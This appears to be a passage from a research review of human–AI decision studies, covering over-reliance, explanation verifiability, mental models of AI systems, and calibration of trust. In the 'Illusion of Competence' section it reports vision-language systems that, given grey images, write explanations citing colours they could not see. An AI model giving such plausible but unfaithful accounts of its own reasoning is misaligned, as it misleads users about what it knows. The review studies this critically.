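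Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern in experiments with 731 people. Participants identified which of four exits a maze led to, helped by a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Without explanations, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Showing the AI's path drawn on the maze made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in hard ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than the answer alone. In another experiment, raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance.

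Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. For 15 people, the path turned blue from that point on, which made the mistake obvious, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Each saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate of over-reliance may not be zero, but people can evidently avoid over-relying on the AI when its mistakes are easy to see.

The researchers designed the maze paths so that every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Ordinary explanations don't guarantee such proof. A user can inspect the truck heatmap in a second and still not know whether the truck is a pickup.

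*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Highlighted text may or may not do this, depending on the question. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

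On this view, an explanation of a single answer can be useful even if it isn't faithful, as long as it lets the user check the answer. Fok and Weld add that even a poor AI could then be worth having. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its user can always tell when. A user who is right 80% of the time without help would accept the AI's correct answers, solve the rest alone, and be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

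To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that it did. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence. The heatmaps tested by Nguyen and colleagues were among the failures. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgements knowing how the studies had turned out, and whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of degree.

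Examples can sometimes help where highlighted features do not. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts predicted incomes or occupations. Similar cases were the only kind of explanation that improved their performance. When predicting incomes, people who saw which features had influenced the AI's predictions did worse than people who had no AI. Similar cases give people evidence about the right answer, as Nguyen's similar photographs did on ImageNet, though not with dog breeds.

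### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps and written reasons on the same visual task, then tested written reasons on a verbal one. The participants were university students in science and technology, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing piece. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. In one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and written reasons. In the other, a smaller network trained on such puzzles supplied the answers and heatmaps, which were made by covering parts of the images in turn, as in Gandomkar's study of lung scans. The table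 combines the two blocks.

| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation. The explanation didn't improve their accuracy further, so the added confidence could lead them to check less carefully. Some of that confidence may have come from considering the puzzle again, since nobody answered a third time without an explanation.

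The explanations did not help students notice the AI's mistakes either. When a student's first answer had differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of about three decisions. Their initial confidence mattered more. Students who were least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure.

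The second study divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten hard puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them. Adding a heatmap, written reasons or the AI's probability for each option did not clearly improve scores over showing the answer alone. The AI was right on six of every ten puzzles, so a student who copied every answer would have scored 60%.

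Students who saw written reasons accepted 84% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 76% and corrected 38%. The difference in corrections was close to significant (p = 0.055 across the groups), but the written reasons came with Claude's answers and the probabilities with the other network's, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

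Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the AI had decided the puzzles where its top answer scored well above its second, and the students who saw probabilities had decided the rest. Together they would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right. This figure was calculated afterwards from existing answers, so a new group might not do as well.

The third study gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Again, six of the ten were right.

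| Display | Correct overall | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's written reasons clearly helped here. Students who saw them accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which greater trust alone cannot explain. They were the only group to do better than the AI, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Some of those failures may not have been over-reliance, because a student who rejected the AI's answer and then chose another wrong option also counted as failing to correct it.

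These results may conflict less than they seem to with those of Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from written reasons on LSAT questions. Cohen's study took its expert reasons from Bansal's, and those reasons helped much less than the AI's. Bansal and colleagues had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same concise and logical tone. ChatGPT-5's reasons for its wrong answers may have contained gaps that a careful reader could find. They may also have compared the options more fully. Cohen's study did not test either possibility.

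Written reasons may suit logic questions because both consist of words, whereas readers have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The tasks also used different AI models and explanations of different quality, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause. Their third study had 20 students per group and no unaided group on the LSAT questions. It justifies testing such explanations further, but it is weak evidence that they would bring the same benefit elsewhere.

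### Scoring the explanation

Another approach is to tell users how good an explanation is. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tries this for people who cannot see the image an AI is describing, such as blind users, and so cannot compare the AI's reasons with the picture.

They devised two scores. Visual fidelity measures whether the details in an explanation are really in the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. A program removes the answers from the text of the explanation, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

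contrastiveness = support for the AI's answer ÷ total support for all the options

In one example, a model was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon", citing a clock and short shadows, but the right answer was "afternoon". Only half of the visual details in its explanation matched the photograph, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support for "noon" scored 0.98, but its support for "afternoon" scored 0.72, which gave a contrastiveness of 0.57. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness gives about 0.29, a warning that the explanation is weak even though it sounds convincing.

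In the main experiment, participants read a question, the AI's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. Thirty participants saw each display for each of two sets of questions. On questions that required common sense, showing the product of the visual fidelity and contrastiveness scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing the explanation alone. Over-reliance fell by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. Because both fell, the scores probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just making them more doubtful. Showing either score alone reduced over-reliance by only about two to four points.

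The control groups make this stronger evidence than the study of error maps by Ray and colleagues. One group saw random scores in the same format, and the real scores led to better judgements, so the presence of a number alone cannot explain the gain. Renaming the score made little difference. How well the scores matched the AI's actual success rate mattered more, accounting for about 60% of the variation in accuracy between displays.

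Nobody saw the answer without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without one. Participants could also answer "unsure", and the accuracy figures exclude those responses. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from the scores changing which questions people felt able to judge.

The scores also depend on a second AI that can see the image. He and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, which was more capable than some of the models it checked. A developer with access to such a model might do better by asking it the original question. Scores from two smaller checking models separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but the researchers did not report a user study with those models.

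### Reasons and sources from chatbots

Chatbots now routinely give reasons with their answers and sometimes show the text they generated before answering. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even accurate reasoning can make errors hard for users to find.

Sources are more promising, at least in principle, because a reader can check them without relying on the model's argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it provided sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a more detailed display that broke answers about research papers into separate claims and set the evidence beside each one. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with this display than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the model and their confidence did not change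 significantly. Judged by trust ratings alone, the display would have seemed to work. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real change in behaviour.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with more expertise and a strong incentive to be right. Teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players answered each question alone, then saw answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. Their accuracy was 42.8% before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterward. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%.

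Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they were not always good at recognising a sound explanation. The presence of quotation marks predicted which explanation they would choose with 70% accuracy. The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and whether it was coherent (72%). Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both players' choices and correct answers. These are correlations, and easier questions may have led to explanations with better evidence.

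The teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but this figure measures over-reliance only in cases where they had been right to begin with. When they had no answer or were not confident, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI's answer in 96% of cases, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. That may still have been their best option, since they had little else to go on. Teams cited the AI systems' explanations as the reason for only 4% of their revised answers, compared with 55% for agreement between the systems.

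In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which an AI was unsure, along with GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. This display was similar to the two-sided one that Bansal and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. People had few chances to correct the AI. Across the wider set of questions, which ranged from graduate-level science to detecting deception, the AI was wrong and unaided people were right on only 8.9%. Xu and colleagues did not test the two answers without explanations, so the explanations may not have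 contributed to the gain.

### Pooled results

A single experiment can give misleading results by chance or because of its particular task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

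People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither comparison changed significantly when the AI explained its answers or showed its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give less attention to explanations and confidence displays.

That conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to find a display that improves decisions in general. But an average near zero can result from benefits when the AI is right offsetting harm when it is wrong, as in Bansal's study, and the meta-analysis did not separate those cases. It also grouped all kinds of explanation, so a drawn path through a maze counted the same as a heatmap. Results varied greatly between experiments, and few experiments could have included explanations written by recent language models.

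The relative ability of people and AI had a much clearer effect. The two together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same interface and equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, in which case users' knowledge of birds may matter more than what the AI shows them.

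## How people come to believe what a system can and cannot do

People who use a system regularly form beliefs about which of its answers to trust. After a few weeks they may believe that it reads signs well but often gets colours wrong, and they will check its answers about colours more carefully whatever the heatmap looks like. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the simplest belief of this kind as a function that takes any input and returns "true" if the person trusts the system to handle it correctly and "false" otherwise. Real mental models are imperfect because people see only a limited number of cases and cannot remember them all.

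Someone could understand exactly how a model turns scores into attention weights and still not know that it struggles with colours. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* argues that people need to analyse how a system behaves as well as understand the technology. In its large online study, people who won more often when playing with an AI agent estimated the agent's abilities better. Good estimates may have helped them win, but winning may also have shown them more of what the agent could do.

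### Measuring a mental model

Prediction tasks, such as failure prediction, measure beliefs through their consequences, so participants do not have to put those beliefs into words. But as Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why*, a count of correct predictions does not reveal which belief caused the errors. They imagine an AI that diagnoses diabetes. A user might not know that it takes the time of day into account, might think it uses a fact that it ignores, or might know all the facts it uses but connect them wrongly. Each mistake would lead to bad predictions but need a different explanation to correct it. If the system is usually right, a high score does not prove much either, because a participant who always expected success would also earn one.

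Ratings are quicker to collect and can cover several abilities separately. For example, researchers ask people how well a system recognises shapes, or what percentage of carrots it detects. They can check the estimated percentage against the system's record, but there is no correct answer to whether a system deserves four out of five for competence. A rating also doesn't show what the person would do with a particular answer from the system.

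Interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which people describe their thoughts as they work, can uncover beliefs researchers had not thought to ask about. These methods take time, so samples are small, and researchers have to interpret what people meant. The questions can also create the beliefs they are supposed to measure. A person who has to say why a music service chose a song will come up with a theory, even if they had none before. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that experimental procedures tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. They see promise in combining prediction tasks with follow-up interviews, which would partly offset the weaknesses of each.

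Schrills and Franke propose a more structured method. Participants would watch a mock AI whose rules the researchers had written, then reconstruct those rules by choosing conditions from a list. The researchers could count the correct, missing and wrongly connected parts of each reconstruction. Schrills and Franke present no data, and the method suits only systems whose rules somebody knows, which excludes most neural networks. The list might also suggest rules that participants would not have thought of.

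### Teaching people how a system works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) compared teaching with experience. The study gave 62 people a music recommender, AuPair, to use at home over five days. They could create radio stations and adjust them by rating songs or asking for more or less of a style. Everyone first had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half then had another 15 minutes on how the system worked internally, such as how it decided that two artists were similar.

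Participants answered six multiple-choice questions on the first day and again on the last. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence score from 1 to 4.

score = sum over the six questions of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × confidence

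The score runs from −24 to 24, and a confident mistake lowers it more than a wrong guess. This penalty distinguishes people who hold false beliefs from people who do not know, which a count of correct answers cannot do.

The taught group scored significantly higher on both days. Neither group's score changed significantly between them, so people learned little about how the recommender worked from five days of use. Yet the untaught group's confidence in its understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a scale of 1 to 7, close to the taught group's 5.3 on the last day.

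The extra lesson and the questions covered the same ways of adjusting a station, so the taught group's lead may exaggerate how much better they understood the system as a whole. It is also unclear how much the understanding helped. Participants' final scores did not predict how satisfied they were with the music. Those whose scores improved most found adjusting their stations more worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers.

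AuPair may be hard to learn from because it played songs without explaining why, so a user with a wrong theory of how it chose them would seldom have found out. In the 2018 study of visual question answering, by contrast, 50 examples with feedback raised accuracy in predicting failures by 13 percentage points.

Kulesza's team then tested how much an explanation should contain. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), 17 people listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the system had chosen it. The printed explanations they received varied in soundness (whether everything in the explanation is true of the system) and completeness (how much of the system it covers). An explanation could be unsound because it described a much simpler rule than the one the system used, or incomplete because it left out whole steps.

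The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements. Three of the four highest scores came from people who received very sound and complete explanations. The researchers had expected moderately sound and complete explanations to work best, but most people who received those scored low. Explanations that were sound but incomplete also led to some of the worst scores. A faithful heatmap is also sound but incomplete, since it correctly shows where the model attended but leaves out everything that happened next.

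Participants did not automatically trust the explanations. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the oversimplified version, and one of them wondered why loudness kept coming up as the reason. Each group had only four or five members, so all these comparisons are tentative. All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of the sheets in front of them listed everything it used. People who look at a heatmap may similarly fill in missing steps by assuming that a model that attended to a truck noticed what they would notice about it.

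### Learning where a system fails

To find out which mistakes people can learn to expect, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a game around an imaginary AI called Marvin. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line, and Marvin said whether each one was defective. Players could not tell for themselves, because the researchers had decided at random what counted as a defect. They could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that worked out the true answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right:

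4 × P(right) > 16 × (1 − P(right)), so P(right) > 0.8

Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and learned to distrust Marvin's verdicts on those, but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. She then learned to distrust the blue ones too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. On average, players came closer to the best possible strategy the longer they played.

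Simple patterns were easier to learn. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (red squares and small circles, for example) than when it failed on one, and they generally earned less as the number of visible features grew. The researchers also varied how consistent the pattern was:

| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on other objects | Average gain from accepting a verdict on other objects | Did players learn? |
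|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly at all |

In the last version, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn patterns with errors on both sides. The payments may partly explain this result. With errors on both sides, even a player who knew the pattern perfectly would have gained only one cent on average by accepting a verdict (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players could win much less by learning it. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing quarter of players in each version to remove people who were not trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

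Players in the game learned immediately and with certainty whether each choice was right, which seldom happens in real work. Still, some real systems fail in simple ways, such as the model in the gallery of error maps, which got half of the colour questions wrong. It is less clear whether people pick up such patterns in ordinary use. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared the effects of different error patterns.

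Users' knowledge of a system can also go out of date. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and all 20 mistakes are about colours. A user who has noticed this checks the 20 colour questions, accepts the rest, and ends up with 100 correct answers. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 90, with five mistakes about colours and five scattered among the other questions. A user who keeps the old habit now accepts five wrong answers and gets 95 right, even though the system has improved. These numbers are invented, but Bansal and colleagues cite experiments of their own in which people and AI performed worse together after a more accurate update, because it introduced mistakes where users had learned to trust the system.

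### First impressions

Two people can see the same successes and failures in a different order and form different beliefs. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students judged whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards", using an AI tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Four of the rules involved things the tool detected well, and four involved things it detected badly. Some students saw the tool's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of a video and listed what the tool had detected there.

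Students who saw the system's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules. The researchers attribute this to a good first impression that led students to over-rely on the system. Another possibility is that these students reached the difficult rules last, when they were tired or in a hurry, though the whole task took only about 20 minutes.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first later underestimated how accurately it detected the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates than students who saw its strengths first. For the things it was bad at, the order made no clear difference to the estimates. Seeing the strengths first therefore gave people a more accurate idea of the tool's strengths but not of its weaknesses, which matter more for catching mistakes.

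A larger follow-up, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), found much less in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box showed where an AI had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was correct for 60% of the 40 photographs. The AI's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

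The order had a small effect on how closely people's boxes agreed with the AI's, but did not affect how accurate or trustworthy they thought the AI was. In the second experiment, participants believed that the developers had updated the AI between two sessions, and the order of the sessions did not affect agreement. Any effects on the quality of people's corrections were small and inconsistent.

The studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Someone who can see whether a box surrounds a face has little need to rely on a first impression of the tool, even when the photograph is blurred. The students in the kitchen study had to search through 30 videos to check the tool's work, so they had more reason to rely on their general opinion of it. If so, first impressions should matter most where checking is hardest, such as with scans that even specialists find difficult to read, though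 neither study tested this directly.

### From one answer to another

Nobody can try a general-purpose language model on every kind of question, so people see how it does on a few and guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 sets of test questions, on subjects from mathematics and law to keeping track of who plays which position in a football match.

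Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and used it during the survey to select more of them. In a final test, BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing pairs that changed people's estimates from pairs that did not, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4, given ten examples to imitate, scored 0.64.

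BERT's predictions suggest that a mistake affects people's beliefs more than a success does. On average, the predicted chance that a person's belief would change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour would hardly affect expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would change them. People may be ranking questions by how hard they are for a person, which would be another case of belief projection.

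Models do not always find the same questions difficult as people do. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly solved an economics problem but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in one football match but lost track in an almost identical problem. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

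Vafa and colleagues argue that a better model can perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries both may give the first model only arithmetic, which it always gets right, and trust the second with all three subjects. If the second model's questions are evenly divided among the subjects, it will get a third of them wrong.

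To see whether this happens with real models, they scored how well people's beliefs matched eight of them. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, from 0 to 1, then

score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The researchers average this over many questions and divide by the highest possible average. α is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. A person with those stakes should use the model only if b is above α ÷ (1 + α). In the game with Marvin, α was 4, so the threshold was 80%. A threshold of 99% means one wrong answer does as much harm as 99 right ones do good.

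| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

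The reversal is very small, however. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 and Alpaca's 0.392 both mean that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. The averages come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the gap could well be due to chance. The score also averages beliefs instead of counting decisions, and a person who insisted on 99% certainty would not have used either model on a typical question of this kind, because 60% is far below their threshold.

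The beliefs were also predictions from BERT. Nobody in the study chose whether to use GPT-4, and users normally know which model they have and see more than one of its answers. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but the evidence that GPT-4 did so is weak, and the models compared are now several generations old.

### Written explanations and a hidden defect

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people discover a specific defect. They used visual question answering systems that give a written reason with each answer. The systems had learned from colour images, but for half of the items the researchers secretly gave them a grey version, while participants always saw the picture in colour. The researchers chose only items that a system answered correctly from the colour image and incorrectly from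 the grey one, so they could attribute every wrong answer to the missing colour.

All 160 participants had normal colour vision. Half saw only the AI's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. Each person judged 32 items, for a total of 5,120 judgements. For every item, they said whether the answer was right and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. If explanations expose defects, the people who saw them should have lowered their ratings for colour but not for the other abilities.

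The table shows the average ratings for the grey images, with equal weight for each of the four combinations of system and dataset.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | +0.46 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | +0.59 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | +0.65 |
| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | +0.48 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | +0.34 |

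Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour, although the system had no colour information and its answers were wrong. One reason is that the explanations mentioned colours. When asked what season a photograph showed, a system given the grey version answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had presumably guessed the green from seeing trees. An explanation stating that the system could not see colours would have revealed the defect, but the systems had learned to write the kind of reasons people give. Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about plausible but unfaithful explanations applies here.

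People who saw wrong answers with explanations rated the system higher than people who saw the same answers without explanations, but not because they believed the answers. They recognised 90% of them as wrong, compared with 88% without explanations, so the study found no increase in over-reliance. They also noticed that the explanations did not match the pictures, and rated their consistency with the image at only 1.5 to 2.0 out of 5.

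Some of the increase may have been justified. Shapes are still visible in a grey image, so a rating of 2.18 for recognising shapes was probably too low, and the explanations may have shown that the system had identified some objects correctly. The explanations made the defect seem less serious but also made it slightly easier to locate. People who read them rated colour 0.37 points below the average for shapes, materials and scene, compared with 0.26 points for people who saw only the answers.

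In Sieker and colleagues' study, explanations created an illusion of competence only when answers were wrong, although the researchers write that explanations increased perceived competence regardless of how well the system performed. When answers about the colour images were right, explanations made almost no difference to the colour rating (4.45 without, 4.43 with), and overall competence fell from 4.48 to 4.29. The fall was due to one system, PJ-X, whose explanations people found less convincing. Ratings were already close to the maximum without explanations, so they had little room to rise.

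The experiment also provides less evidence about lasting beliefs than readers might infer from its questions. Each participant saw a mixture of systems, datasets and colour conditions, and rated the AI separately for each item. The researchers mixed the items to stop people from getting used to one pattern, but this also kept them from learning over time that a particular system was colour-blind. Someone who saw only the defective system 32 times in a row might have worked this out, with or without explanations. As in the 2020 study by Alipour and colleagues, the very small p-values probably overstate the evidence, because each person supplied many ratings.

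Developers often score explanations automatically by how closely they resemble ones written by people, but such a measure would not have revealed the problem. On one of these measures, explanations produced from colour images scored 0.71 to 0.76, and those from grey images scored 0.70 to 0.74.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, and discover the gaps only when they have to explain it or use what they know. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from trusting a system too much, because a person can be suspicious of a system and still overestimate how well they understand it.

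Detecting the illusion requires measuring both how well people think they understand and how well they actually do. The kitchen study measured both. After finishing with the rules, students saw 12 video frames, each with a search query, and predicted whether the tool would count the frame as a match. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who had not, where guessing would give about 50%. But students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

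The effect of explanations on confidence depended on first impressions, and was clear among students who had seen the tool's weaknesses first. Without explanations, those students were less confident than those who had seen its strengths first. With explanations, this difference largely disappeared, although their predictions were no better. Everyone predicted poorly, so the doubt that the explanations removed had been reasonable.

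With 54 students who saw explanations and 56 who did not, the study could have missed a real change in accuracy of up to about five percentage points in either direction. The results therefore show that any gain from the explanations was small, but they do not rule one out. The students also did not rate their understanding again after the test, so the study could not show whether the illusion persists after people see their own mistakes.

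In *HIVE*, participants rated their own understanding lower once they learned their scores. Users of the music recommender who had not been taught how it worked never learned their scores, and they were more confident after five days than at the start.

Ordinary users rarely receive a score, so false confidence could affect how carefully they check. In the kitchen study, students who had explanations ran significantly fewer searches for each rule than those without. They may have searched less because they felt they understood the tool, or because the explanations gave them information they would otherwise have searched for. The second reason has some support, since they made no more mistakes about the rules than the students who searched more.
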